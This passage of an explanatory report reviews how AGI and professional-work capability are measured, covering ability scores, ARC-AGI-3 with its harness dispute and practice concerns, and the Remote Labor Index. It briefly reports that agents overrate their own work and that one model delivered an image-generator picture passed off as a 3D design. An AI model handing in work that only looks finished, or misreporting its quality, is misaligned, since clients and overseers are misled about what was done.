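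Fourati also argues that 24 is more realistic because it is close to GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual reasoning puzzles, where two versions of the model scored roughly 18 and 10 per cent. This is weak support, because a percentage of puzzles solved is not comparable to an average over ten abilities, and comparing 24 with results on other benchmarks would have given a very different picture. He also calculated a coherence score of 67 for Gemini 3 Pro, a Google model, using 17 ordinary benchmarks. None of these tests memory over days, so the two scores don't show that models improved from 24 to 67.

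### Do the abilities go together in machines?

Fourati draws partly on psychology to argue for penalising gaps. In people, mental abilities depend on one another, and an extreme weakness in one usually goes with wider impairment. If abilities were linked in the same way in AI systems, a high score in reasoning would be some evidence about untested abilities.

Benchmark results show a strong common factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed 156 language models on ten benchmarks and found that one factor explained 75 per cent of the variation in scores. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) put the figure at 90 per cent, though with only 19 models and five benchmarks. One study reviewed in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) found a factor that affected every benchmark and explained 65.6 per cent of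 the variance.

The similarity to human *g* may be superficial. If children aged five to fifteen all take the same tests, nearly all the scores will rise together, because older children are better at almost everything. A sample of language models mixes small and large ones in the same way. Hendrycks and colleagues cite two studies from 2024 that found that many model capabilities correlate highly with the amount of computation used in training. A common factor could therefore largely reflect model size, without showing that one ability supports another.

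The choice of benchmarks also matters. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* covers mainly knowledge, mathematics, science and programming. Even within that range, it reports almost no correlation (0.04) between a programming test and a hard test of general knowledge. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* treats its own strong factor partly as a warning that popular benchmarks measure much the same thing.

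These studies also can't show how memory storage relates to the other abilities, because if every model scores zero on a test, the scores don't vary and a correlation can't be calculated. GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics and none in memory storage, a combination that would be extraordinary in a person and that the common factor doesn't reveal.

### Does a human test measure the same thing in a model?

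Reciting a list of twelve words backwards is hard for a person because they have to hold the words in mind. A language model has the whole list in its context window, so the same task may tell us little about any similar limit in the model. Psychologists call the property at issue measurement invariance, which a test has if two test-takers with the same level of an ability can expect the same score, whichever group they belong to.

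*Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) argues that researchers have validated human tests only on humans, and that it is a mistake to treat a model's score as strong evidence of the corresponding human trait. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) offers some evidence that such scores can mislead, and warns that a model might appear unbiased on a sexism questionnaire and still behave in a biased way. But that study concerned attitudes and morality, so its results may not carry over to tests of ability.

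Visual puzzles provide more direct evidence. Khoja and Hiscott report that top models score 15 to 40 points higher on Raven-style puzzles when they get a verbal description instead of the picture, enough to move them from below most people to above most people. They also describe an engineer who enlarged some visual logic puzzles without changing the logic. The models did much worse on the enlarged puzzles, though people would hardly notice the difference. Khoja and Hiscott conclude that the models' weakness is probably in perception, not reasoning. If so, the picture version of the test, a standard measure of reasoning in people, partly measures perception in models.

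A high score could also reflect memory, because a model may have seen an exam's questions, or very similar ones, during training. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend testing with reworded questions and with similar but new ones, and they count many passes only if the model also passes checks for memorisation. These precautions can catch a model that has learned the answers, but they can't establish that a score achieved without memorisation means the same as it would for a person.

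Hendrycks and colleagues partly avoid this objection by treating Raven's matrices as a direct measure of the ability to find abstract rules, not as a sign of overall intelligence. On that reading, the 57 summarizes how many of the listed tasks GPT-5 could do. This is reasonable, but it gives up much of what makes human intelligence tests useful, because a short test of a person predicts a great deal about what they can do elsewhere.

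The Google DeepMind plan by Burnell and colleagues also covers ten mental faculties, but it would improve on the pass marks. Testers would use unpublished questions and report where the system falls in the distribution of human results for each faculty, so a small improvement would be visible even if it didn't cross a threshold. But human results on the same tasks wouldn't prove that people and models use the same ability to do them.

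### Workarounds, and rating the task instead

A system can sometimes make up for a missing ability with workarounds that Hendrycks and colleagues call "capability contortions". An agent that searches the web can check a fact it would otherwise have invented, and one with a large context window can reread last week's correspondence. In their view, long contexts take a lot of computation, can overload a model's attention, and don't scale to work that builds up over days or weeks. Searching for documents doesn't give a system lasting experience of its own.

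People use workarounds too. A receptionist with a poor memory can keep good notes, and her employer may never notice. Notes would be enough for recording which patients want a morning appointment, but probably not for learning to tell from a caller's voice that something is seriously wrong. No single formula for combining ten scores can be right for both tasks.

ADeLe (annotated demand levels) rates each task separately, which avoids having to choose a formula. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) introduced it, and *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) explains how it works. Raters score questions from many public benchmarks on how much each demands of various mental abilities and kinds of knowledge. They follow written scoring guides, so questions from different benchmarks end up on the same scales. Researchers then look at how a model's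 success on these questions changes as each demand increases. They can use the results to train a separate program, called an assessor, to predict whether the model will succeed on a new question.

In an invented example, writing a letter to appeal a refused insurance claim might rate 4 for specialist knowledge, 3 for reasoning and 0 for memory of earlier sessions. Handling the whole dispute over two months might have the same ratings for knowledge and reasoning but a 4 for memory. A model with no lasting memory could do well on the letter and badly on the dispute. The difference in memory ratings would explain why, without anyone having to decide whether memory should count for a tenth of intelligence.

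ADeLe's battery is only as broad as the benchmarks it draws on. A question that a model answers in one sitting can't test what the model remembers a week later, so predictions about the two-month dispute would need new kinds of test. ADeLe also doesn't set a level at which a system becomes AGI. An employer deciding which tasks to hand over would probably find its predictions more useful than a total out of 100, but she couldn't use them to judge whether the system was as capable as an educated adult.

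## Measuring how quickly a system learns something new

Scores and ratings of mental abilities show what a system can do on the day of the test, but not how it learned to do it. Suppose two receptionists both handle a dental practice's new diary software well. One used it for three years in her last job. The other had never seen it and learned it in an afternoon. Both would get the same mark on a skills test, but an employer who expects to change the software again next year would prefer the second receptionist.

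François Chollet, an AI researcher, built a definition of intelligence on this difference. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) he defines it as "a measure of its skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks", where "its" refers to the system. Three further terms make the definition work:

- **Prior knowledge** is what the system has before it starts on the task, whether evolution or a programmer put it there.
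- **Experience** is the practice and information it gets while learning.
- **Generalization difficulty** is, roughly, how far the situations in the test are from the ones it practised on. If the receptionist has booked ten check-ups, an eleventh is easy. Merging two patients' records, when nobody has shown her how, is much harder.

If two systems start with similar knowledge and get similar experience, the one that ends up with more skill is the more intelligent. *On the link between conscious function and general intelligence* (2022) puts this as a fraction:

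**intelligence ≈ speed of gaining new skills / (prior knowledge + experience)**

Chollet includes the denominator because developers can otherwise raise a system's skill just by supplying enough data or hand-written rules. The resulting system can be very good at many tasks but unable to do anything else, as Deep Blue was with chess. In the schema, he adds practice and built-in knowledge to the budget *c*.

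Nobody can fill in the lower half for a real system, because there is no agreed way to quantify what a person brings from evolution and childhood, or what a language model has absorbed from its training data. It is also debatable whether intelligence is only learning speed. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) is partly a dialogue, and the speaker who answers the questions doubts that the everyday idea of intelligence reduces to skill-acquisition efficiency, but accepts that such efficiency is one manifestation of it. Employers would probably agree, since they also pay for what people already know.

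### A formula for intelligence in general

Twelve years earlier, Shane Legg, who had suggested the name AGI, and Marcus Hutter proposed a definition with no reference to people at all. Their *Universal Intelligence* (2007) measures an agent by its success across every environment that a computer could simulate:

**Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(μ, π), summed over every environment μ in E**

- **Υ** (upsilon) is the agent's universal intelligence.
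- **π** is the agent, meaning any rule that picks the next action from what has happened so far.
- **E** is the set of all computable environments that pay out rewards with a limited total.
- **μ** is one of these environments, for instance a game of noughts and crosses that pays a reward for winning.
- **V(μ, π)** is the total reward the agent can expect to earn in that environment.
- **K(μ)** is the environment's complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates it.

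The factor 2^(−K(μ)) is a weight that halves with every extra bit in the environment's shortest program. An environment with a 10-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024, and one with a 20-bit program about one in a million, so simple environments dominate the total. Legg and Hutter justify this weighting by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports their attempt to tie intelligence to good decisions in many environments, but rejects Occam's razor as a reason for the weights.

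Nobody can compute Υ exactly, because nobody can compute K. You can keep finding shorter programs for an environment, but to prove that one is the shortest, you would have to rule out every shorter one. Some of those run for ever, and no general method can tell a program that will never stop from one that is merely slow. The sum also has infinitely many terms. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) call the measure "only asymptotically computable". They say that turning it into a practical test is therefore not straightforward, and they offer an approximation.

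Both definitions favour fast learners. An agent that takes a long time to work out an environment misses rewards, which lowers V. But Legg and Hutter's formula doesn't adjust for what the agent knew beforehand. An agent whose designers had built in good strategies for the simplest environments would score as well as one that had discovered them. The first agent would score lower under Chollet's definition. He also thinks a measure of intelligence only makes sense for a particular range of tasks, and that general AI should be compared with people on tasks that rely on the same basic knowledge.

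### From coloured grids to games without instructions

The ARC-AGI benchmarks are Chollet's attempt to test this. They can't measure everyone's prior knowledge, so they are designed to make it irrelevant. The tasks use only what psychologists call core knowledge, such as the idea that objects persist and can collide, simple geometry, and the recognition that some things act with a goal. They contain no words, numbers, or conventions such as green for "go". The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, describes all three versions in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026).

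| | ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | ARC-AGI-2 (March 2025) | ARC-AGI-3 (March 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the test-taker sees | Pairs of small coloured grids, before and after a change | The same, with rules that take several steps | A 64×64 grid that changes after each move |
| What they have to do | Work out the rule and apply it to a new grid | The same | Work out how a game works and what wins it, then win it |
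| Typical time for a person | About 30 seconds | About 5 minutes | About 8 minutes for a successful attempt at a whole game |

In the first version, a rule might be that loose pieces fall to the bottom of the grid, or that everything disappears except the largest shape. A person looks at a few examples, usually sees the rule quickly, and draws the missing grid. A puzzle in the second version might require applying two or three such rules in the right order.

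The third version gives no examples and no goal. A player has up to five keys and an undo button, and in some games she can also click on a square. She might press a key and see a block move, walk it into a wall, notice that touching a certain shape opens a gap, and guess that the gap is the way out. One game, code-named tu93, is a maze with guards and moving patrols. The first level is easy enough to serve as a tutorial, and later levels combine what the earlier ones taught. Of the 135 games, 25 are public, with 183 levels in total according to *Schema* (2026), which describes a system for learning such games. The other 110 are private and split into two sets. ARC Prize uses one of these, the semi-private set of 55 games, to test companies' models.

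ARC Prize says humans can solve 100 per cent of the games, but that doesn't mean a typical person can solve them all. ARC Prize tested each candidate game on ten members of the public in San Francisco, and considered it for the benchmark only if at least two of them completed every level. OpenAI estimates from ARC Prize's logs that the average tester would have scored 48 per cent on the public games.

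### Counting moves

The score depends on the number of moves as well as on finishing. For each level, let *h* be the human baseline and *a* the number of moves the AI system makes:

**level score = (h / a)², up to a maximum of 1.15**

(The formula in the paper applies the cap before squaring, which would allow 1.32, but the text gives 115 per cent as the maximum.)

If the baseline is 10 moves, a system that takes 10 gets full marks, one that takes 20 gets 25 per cent, and one that takes 100 gets 1 per cent. Because the ratio is squared, blind trial and error earns almost nothing. ARC Prize also stops a model once it has used five times the baseline on a level. This has little effect on the model's score, since finishing at that point would earn only 4 per cent.

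Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first is worth 1/15 of the marks and the fifth is worth 5/15. A system that finished each of the first four levels in twice the baseline number of moves, and then got stuck, would score 10/15 × 25 per cent, or about 17 per cent. A system that finished only the first four levels could score at most 67 per cent, however efficient it was.

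ARC Prize sets *h* to the median number of moves among people who completed the level, using the higher of the two middle values when there is an even number of people. People who gave up don't count, so the baseline is stricter than the performance of a typical participant. At launch it was stricter still, set by the second-best of the ten players, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. ARC Prize relaxed the rule within weeks.

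Only moves count against the score. A model can reason for any length of time between moves, but restarting a level counts as a move, as *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) explains. The number of moves is a sensible proxy for experience in Chollet's sense, because each move reveals something about the game. But it leaves out experience from before the game started, which is nearly all of a language model's experience.

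### Six months from 0.5 to 99.9 per cent

Every leading model scored below 1 per cent at launch in March 2026. The best result in the revised paper is 0.50 per cent, for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. In April, Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives* reported that Chollet thought any rapid improvement would be real progress towards AGI.

Scores rose quickly. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8 per cent, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16 per cent in July. In September OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent in one test and 99.9 per cent in another, on the same 55 semi-private games. The only announced differences between the two tests were the harness and how much reasoning the model did.

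ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the results for each setting of the model's reasoning effort, which controls how much it works through before answering:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

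The amount of reasoning makes a large difference on the standard harness, although Astra oddly does better with none than with a little. It hardly matters on the other harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scores 34 points higher on the second harness with no extra reasoning than on the standard one at full effort.

### What the two harnesses measure

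The dispute behind these figures began before Astra. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributed GPT-5.6 Sol's poor results to the standard harness, which threw away the model's private reasoning after every move. The model could still see its past moves and the brief notes in its replies, but it had to work the game out again each time. When the record grew past 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest part.

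OpenAI changed two settings for GPT-5.6 Sol. One kept the model's reasoning from move to move, and the other, called compaction, summarised a long history instead of cutting off its beginning. The model's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and it produced a sixth as much text. ARC Prize's Provider Adapter harness also keeps reasoning between moves and uses compaction when it runs Astra.

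OpenAI had an obvious interest in a higher score, but its argument is good, because the human testers could remember their thoughts between moves. ARC Prize had originally kept harnesses out of its official results because builders could put their own understanding of the games into them. That risk is real, since Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0 per cent on a variant of one game without a special harness and 97.1 per cent with one, yet stayed at 0 on another game with the same harness. But keeping a model's reasoning gives it no hints about any game, and OpenAI uses the same settings in its ordinary products.

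ARC Prize now reports both results, which it says measure different things. The standard harness compares models from different companies through the same minimal interface, where each model must decide what to write down. ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games this way. The Provider Adapter harness measures how well a model does with the memory features its maker designed for it. An employer choosing a system would care more about the second result, because she would be using those features.

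The 99.9 per cent shouldn't be compared with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8, because the two scores came from different harnesses, though many people compared them, including TNW in its launch coverage. On the standard harness, the score rose from 7.8 to 62.7 per cent, which is a better measure of the progress and still an enormous change between two models from the same company.

Scores from other harnesses need more caution. Strands Agents, which makes an open-source agent toolkit, says Claude Opus 5 scored 99.95 per cent in its harness, more than three times the official result. The figure is self-reported, and outside developers can normally test only on the public games, which are easier and which anyone can study in advance. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* includes public-set scores of 5.2 per cent for one general-purpose harness and 95.3 per cent for a harness into which ARC Prize put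 as much human knowledge as it could.

### Fewer moves than people

With its reasoning preserved, Astra at maximum effort needed fewer moves than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize found that leading models tend either to fail to understand how a game works or to understand it and then play about as efficiently as people. It had expected the number of moves to keep distinguishing people from AI even after AI could finish the games.

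Astra's notes give some idea of how it did this. During the game, it made up a compressed shorthand to record the positions of objects, the rules it had inferred and its unfinished plans. In a separate test that let it write and run code, it built small programs for individual games. For the game tu93, it started with a maze solver, then added rules for combat and a model of the patrols. ARC Prize is right to keep that test separate from the human comparison, since the human players had no such tools.

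The benchmark measures efficiency in moves, but people are well ahead on other measures, such as cost. Astra's run that scored 99.9 per cent cost $18,817, or about $340 a game, while ARC Prize paid its human testers roughly $13 for each game they attempted, before bonuses.

### Had the models practised?

Chollet says a high score proves little if the system has had unlimited practice on similar tasks. ARC Prize believes this happened with the first two versions, whether or not the companies intended it. Without seeing the private questions, a company can have a model invent new puzzles in the same style, solve them and check the answers automatically, then train on the successful solutions. After millions of repetitions, the training covers so many of the possible puzzles that any new one closely resembles some the model has already practiced.

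ARC Prize's evidence comes from the reasoning of Gemini 3 Deep Think, a Google model. These benchmarks store each colour as a number, with green as 3 and magenta as 6. The model matched the numbers to the right colours, although the prompt mentioned neither the colours nor ARC-AGI. This shows that the format was already familiar to the model, evidently because it had appeared many times in training, but it doesn't prove that this exposure produced the model's score.

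A more direct demonstration is Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026). The company trained a tiny model from scratch, using only ARC data, in a little over four hours on one chip. The model solved about 76 per cent of the public evaluation tasks in ARC-AGI-1, a score similar to those of much larger reasoning models. Yet it can't write a sentence, and nobody would call it generally intelligent. It scored only about 17 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, so training on the format helps a small model much less when the rules have several steps.

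ARC Prize made the private games in ARC-AGI-3 harder than the public ones, with mostly different mechanics. The designers also checked whether games were too similar to each other. Two games were probably too alike if one program could solve both while being at least 50 per cent shorter than two separate solutions. The harness that worked so well on one game failed completely on another, which suggests that the games really do differ.

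These measures make it very unlikely that Astra had memorised the answers, although there is a small risk of leaks from the semi-private set, because the games pass through a company's own servers whenever ARC Prize tests its model. The measures do less to rule out practice on similar games. Once the public games were out, any company could have generated thousands like them and trained on those. ARC Prize says only that it discounts such preparation "to the extent possible", and its report on Astra describes no test for it. Astra's efficiency doesn't rule out practice either, since a player who had already solved thousands of grid games would also need fewer moves.

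Some practice with similar games would not invalidate Astra's result. The human testers had grown up with games and screens, and their scores were not adjusted for that. If training on invented games helps a model play games with different rules, that is real but limited generalization. The most reasonable conclusion is that Astra can learn an unfamiliar game of this kind in very few moves. Whether it is an efficient learner in Chollet's full sense depends on how much of this practice it had. OpenAI could help settle that by publishing the figure.

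### Why a full score is not proof of AGI

ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. It said from the start that a saturated benchmark, one on which scores can hardly rise further, would not prove that a system had this ability. After Astra's result, it called the model "meaningful progress towards generalization" but declined to call it AGI.

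The main reason is that the games cover so little. They all use the same kind of grid and a handful of controls. The same move in the same situation always has the same effect, and every level has a fixed way to win. A new employee often has to learn from colleagues who contradict each other, and may never find out whether she made the right choice. Most of the games also take a person only a few minutes, so they don't test learning that has to last through weeks of work.

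The way ARC Prize chooses its tasks also limits what can be inferred from the scores. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), its report on the previous year's competition, describes every version of the benchmark as "easy for humans, hard for AI". The designers chose tasks that AI was bad at when they made each version, and never meant them to represent human learning as a whole. The 0.5 per cent in March therefore didn't mean that AI had one two-hundredth of a person's ability to learn, and 99.9 per cent doesn't mean that it now has all of that ability.

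ARC Prize expects the gap between AI and people to keep changing, and plans to build new tests as AI systems master the old ones. It has not yet published a successor to ARC-AGI-3. In its report on Astra, it says it is exploring how to test open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems. Both would be harder to score than a game, because neither has a definite point at which the system has won, and there is no obvious way to choose ten members of the public for the baseline.

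## How often AI delivers paid work of professional quality

The Remote Labor Index tests whether AI agents can complete freelance jobs to a standard that a client would accept, using jobs that professionals have already completed. Its main measure is the automation rate, the share of projects on which human judges consider the AI's work at least as good as the professional's. The best rate rose from 2.5 per cent in October 2025 to 15.8 per cent in July 2026. Leading models now score above 80 per cent on two other tests of professional work, GDPval and APEX-Agents, largely because those tests use different tasks and scoring methods.

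### 240 freelance projects

The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, built the index with the data company Scale AI. According to *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), the team advertised on Upwork, a website where clients hire freelancers, and bought samples of past work for an average of $41 each. The 358 freelancers they recruited had worked an average of 2,341 hours on the site. The team collected 550 projects, removed the unsuitable ones, and added a few dozen from other sources. They keep 230 of the final 240 private.

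Each project consists of a written brief, the client's files and the professional's finished work. One client wants 3D models and five short animations of a new pair of earbuds, and supplies only pictures. Another wants a browser game in which falling objects merge into bigger ones. A third wants an engagement ring redrawn with a different cut of stone.

The median project took the professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. The averages are much higher, at 28.9 hours and $633, because a few projects were very large (the longest took 450 hours). The freelancers reported these figures themselves. The averages work out to about $22 an hour, so the comparison group *H* is ordinary working freelancers. A system that matched them would not necessarily match an expensive design studio.

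The projects cover 23 of Upwork's 64 categories. Mazeika and colleagues left out jobs that need a team, such as project management, and jobs that need conversation with the client, such as tutoring. They also left out work that takes time to evaluate, such as improving a website's position in search results. These exclusions probably make the test easier for AI. But they also dropped most kinds of writing, partly because models could already do many of those jobs, and that makes the test harder. An automation rate of 15.8 per cent therefore doesn't mean that AI can do 15.8 per cent of freelance work, let alone of all remote work.

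### What the judges decide

Three trained judges separately read each project's brief, open both versions, and decide whether the AI's work satisfies the brief as well as the professional's and whether "a reasonable client" would accept it. The majority verdict decides the result. If the professional's version has a minor flaw, the judges have to forgive a similar flaw in the AI's. Mazeika and colleagues first tried detailed checklists, but an agent could satisfy every item and still hand in work that looked amateurish.

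The judges agreed with each other 94.4 per cent of the time, but chance could explain most of this because nearly every project failed. Two judges who each passed 3 per cent of the projects at random would also agree about 94 per cent of the time. The team's audits are better evidence. The team rechecked every AI success and searched a random sample of 50 projects for work that the judges had wrongly failed. It found none in the sample, though 50 projects are too few to rule out an error rate of up to 5.8 per cent. The true success rate in 2025 could have been a few points above 2.5 per cent, but it was certainly low.

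### From 6 projects to 38

The scores below come from the leaderboard in Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*. The last column is the rate multiplied by 240.

| System | Automation rate | Projects |
|---|---|---|
| Manus, the best agent in October 2025 | 2.5% | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3.75% | 9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.17% | 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |

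Some early reports gave Fable 5 a slightly higher score, such as the 16.1 per cent in the newsletter Import AI (2026). The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* explains that the team had results for only 218 projects when the US government restricted access to the model. A score of 16.1 per cent corresponds to 35 successes out of 218, and the later figure of 15.8 per cent fits 38 out of 240, so Fable 5 evidently completed three of the remaining 22 projects.

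The models succeeded on so few projects that small differences between them could easily be luck. Opus 4.8, for example, beat GPT-5.5 by only five projects. Fable 5's score has a margin of error of about five percentage points either way from sample size alone, but its lead over Opus 4.8 is probably too large to be luck.

The 23 July leaderboard had no model newer than Fable 5, so it does not include GPT-6 Astra. The best current rate may therefore well be higher than 15.8 per cent.

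The successes in 2025 were also on cheaper jobs. Manus succeeded on 2.5 per cent of the projects, but Scale AI calculated that it would have earned $1,720 of the $143,991 that the freelancers earned for the whole set, or 1.2 per cent.

### How much the new set-up helped

The agents of 2026 worked under much better conditions than those of 2025. In the original tests, the standard time limit was one hour, and the agents could spend up to $30 on each project but used only $2.34 on average. For the July results, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes a limit of 24 hours, a powerful graphics chip for jobs that needed one, and a computer with more than 30 professional programs. The budget was $50 a project for most models and $150 for Fable 5, which costs more to run. The agents ran in the companies' own coding harnesses, Claude Code for Anthropic's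 models and Codex CLI for OpenAI's, with the added ability to take screenshots, click and type.

They also gave each agent a critic, a second agent that opens the files, takes screenshots and checks everything against the brief as a demanding client would. The first agent revises its work until the critic accepts it or the money runs out. They added the critic because agents tend to overrate their own work. They say it improves results but give no figure.

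The published results don't include a run of an older model under the new conditions, which would show how much of the gain came from the set-up. There are two partial comparisons, the first of which involves Opus 4.5. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026), a review for the research organisation Epoch AI, reports that Opus 4.5 already had more software and a much longer time limit than the original agents. The model still scored under 4 per cent, so time and software alone did not achieve much.

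The second comparison is between the three July models, which all ran in the new set-up. Fable 5 completed almost twice as many projects as Opus 4.8. Its budget was three times as large, but its higher price would have offset at least part of that advantage. Much of the rise from 4.17 to 8.33 per cent may therefore come from the critic and the new harnesses, while the rise from 8.33 to 15.8 per cent probably comes mostly from a better model.

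Clients could use the same set-up, but it can be expensive. If every project had used Fable 5's full $150 budget, each acceptable project would have cost about $950, compared with an average of $633 for the professionals. Actual spending was lower because the team chose budgets that most projects would not use up.

Mazeika and colleagues' measure of savings, "autoflation", avoids this problem without solving it. It calculates how much cheaper the whole set of projects becomes if the client uses AI wherever its work is acceptable and costs less. The formula leaves out the cost of failed attempts and of identifying them.

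### What was wrong with the rest

Mazeika and colleagues sorted the problems in roughly 400 evaluations from 2025. Many submissions had more than one problem:

| Problem | Share of submissions |
|---|---|
| Quality below a professional standard | 45.6% |
| Incomplete work | 35.7% |
| Corrupt, empty or unusable files | 17.6% |
| Files that did not match each other | 14.8% |

Some of the failures were very basic. One agent delivered an 8-second video instead of an 8-minute one, and others drew childlike pictures out of simple shapes. In one set of renders, the design of the house changed from one angle to the next. An agent asked to change the stone in a client's ring ignored the client's picture and produced two new rings that did not match each other.

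The successes were mostly in audio, image generation, report writing and interactive charts. For example, agents could separate a singer's voice from the accompaniment or design an advertisement. Scale AI concluded that agents were good at making something from scratch but bad at editing what a client had supplied or following a detailed brief. This would explain why impressive demonstrations were common while finished commissions were rare, since a demonstration usually starts from scratch.

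By July 2026 the work looked much better. Fable 5's ring was far closer to the professional's, although the prongs that hold the stone were crudely rounded. Its animated advertisement for a tree-care company moved more smoothly and matched the voiceover better. It also drew a more accurate floor plan than the other two new models did. But the Center for AI Safety judged that a client would not accept any of the three pieces as finished work.

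GPT-5.5 failed the floor-plan project in a different way. The client wanted a bathroom redesigned, with photorealistic pictures of the result and the 3D model behind them. GPT-5.5 supplied an attractive picture, but it made the picture with an image generator, and its 3D model was a malformed block with no surface detail. The picture was therefore not based on a design with walls and fittings at known distances, which is what makes an architect's picture useful.

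### An AI judge that was too generous

Human judging is slow and expensive, so the Center for AI Safety tried to automate it with an AI judge that opens both versions in the relevant programs, inspects them and decides whether a client would accept the AI's work. The team adjusted the judge's pass mark until it gave the right overall success rate for four earlier systems, about 3.3 per cent, and then used it on two new models.

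It passed 17.9 per cent of GPT-5.5's projects, nearly three times the 6.25 per cent that the human judges passed. It passed 18.8 per cent of Opus 4.8's, more than twice the human judges' 8.33 per cent.

The Center for AI Safety attributes this to the AI judge having the same weaknesses as the agents it grades. To catch the fake bathroom, a judge has to open the 3D model and examine its geometry, and agents are still bad at using 3D software. The original adjustment could not reveal this problem because a judge can get the overall rate right while passing the wrong projects. Most of the earlier systems' work was also probably so poor that any judge would have rejected it.

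The team still considers the AI judge useful for tracking relative progress, because it ranked the models correctly. It is less useful for measuring how fast AI is improving, because it showed the success rate rising almost sixfold between the earlier systems and Opus 4.8, while human judges found a two-and-a-half-fold rise.

### Longer projects are not harder

Researchers often summarise an AI agent's ability as a time horizon, which is the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. This only makes sense if tasks that take people longer are also harder for AI. The Center for AI Safety tested that assumption by grouping the projects by how long they had taken the professionals. Each model's success rate was about the same or slightly higher on longer projects.

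The kind of work mattered more than how long it would take a person, so an employer deciding what to delegate would learn little from the hours alone. A skilled professional can transcribe a piece of music or try out a fast-moving game fairly quickly, but current models can't do either. But they finish in minutes some digital art and programming that would take a person hours.

The results give no sign that models do well on short projects and badly on long ones, but the data are too thin to rule out a mild decline in success as projects get longer. GPT-5.5 had 15 successes, spread across several groups, and 16 per cent of the projects have no completion time.

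### Why other tests give much higher scores

GPT-5.5 scored 6.25 per cent on the Remote Labor Index. It scored 84.9 per cent on GDPval, OpenAI's own test of professional work, according to the company's *Introducing GPT-5.5*.

OpenAI's GDPval covers 44 occupations in the nine industries that contribute most to US output, all of them occupations in which people do much of the work on a computer. Experts wrote 30 tasks for each occupation. In one task, an account manager at a medical equipment company has to prepare a quote from a price list. Graders from the same occupation compare the AI's work with an expert's, without knowing which is which. A model's score is the share of tasks on which graders judge its work to be as good as the expert's or better.

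APEX-Agents covers investment banking, management consulting and corporate law. It comes from Mercor, a company that licenses expert-written tasks. In one task, the agent has to decide whether the data exposed in a breach count as personal data under European privacy law. The file system contains the relevant documents, along with another client's files and the privacy laws of other places.

The table draws on Brand and Burnham's comparison, with later scores in the last row.

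| | Remote Labor Index | GDPval | APEX-Agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of tasks | Past freelance projects | Experts wrote them | Experts wrote them and made them harder for models |
| Typical output | Designs, 3D models, video, audio | Documents and spreadsheets | A text answer |
| Average human time | 29 hours | 7 hours | 2 hours |
| Information supplied | Only what the job needs | Only what the job needs | Far more than the job needs |
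| Grading | People compare it with a professional's work | People compare it with a professional's work | AI checks it against a list of required facts |
| Best score, February 2026 | 4% | 74% | 30% |
| Latest best score | 15.8% (Fable 5) | 84.9% (GPT-5.5) | 82.4% (Gemini 4 Argon) |

Differences in the type of output probably explain most of the gap between 74 and 4 per cent. GDPval is mainly research and writing, which language models do well, while the Remote Labor Index is mainly visual and audio work, which they do badly. The index's designers removed most of the writing. Brand and Burnham also mention the longer human hours on the Remote Labor Index, which seemed a reasonable explanation in February but is a weaker one after the July finding about project length.

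APEX-Agents has short tasks and mostly text answers, but its result is still only 30 per cent, partly because the tasks' creators used language models to help make them harder. The agents also had to find the right documents among irrelevant ones, without web access. Mercor's *The AI Productivity Index for Agents* also uses a strict standard, counting a task as complete only if the agent meets every requirement on a single attempt. If a task has five requirements and an agent has an independent 80 per cent chance of meeting each one, it will complete the task only 33 per cent of the time, even though most of its work is correct.

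GDPval's marking is more forgiving, and appearance may influence it. When OpenAI launched the test in 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 had the best result, at 47.6 per cent. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Can Already Do Some Work Tasks* notes that it was especially strong on document formatting and slide layout. Clients care about layout, but more about whether the numbers are right. Brand and Burnham point out that OpenAI has said little about how it gets graders to think like paying customers. They also found that about 5 per cent of the tasks are set at a time that has since passed. One is to analyse the energy market for the first half of 2025, which is easier for a model that can look up what happened.

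### What has changed since February

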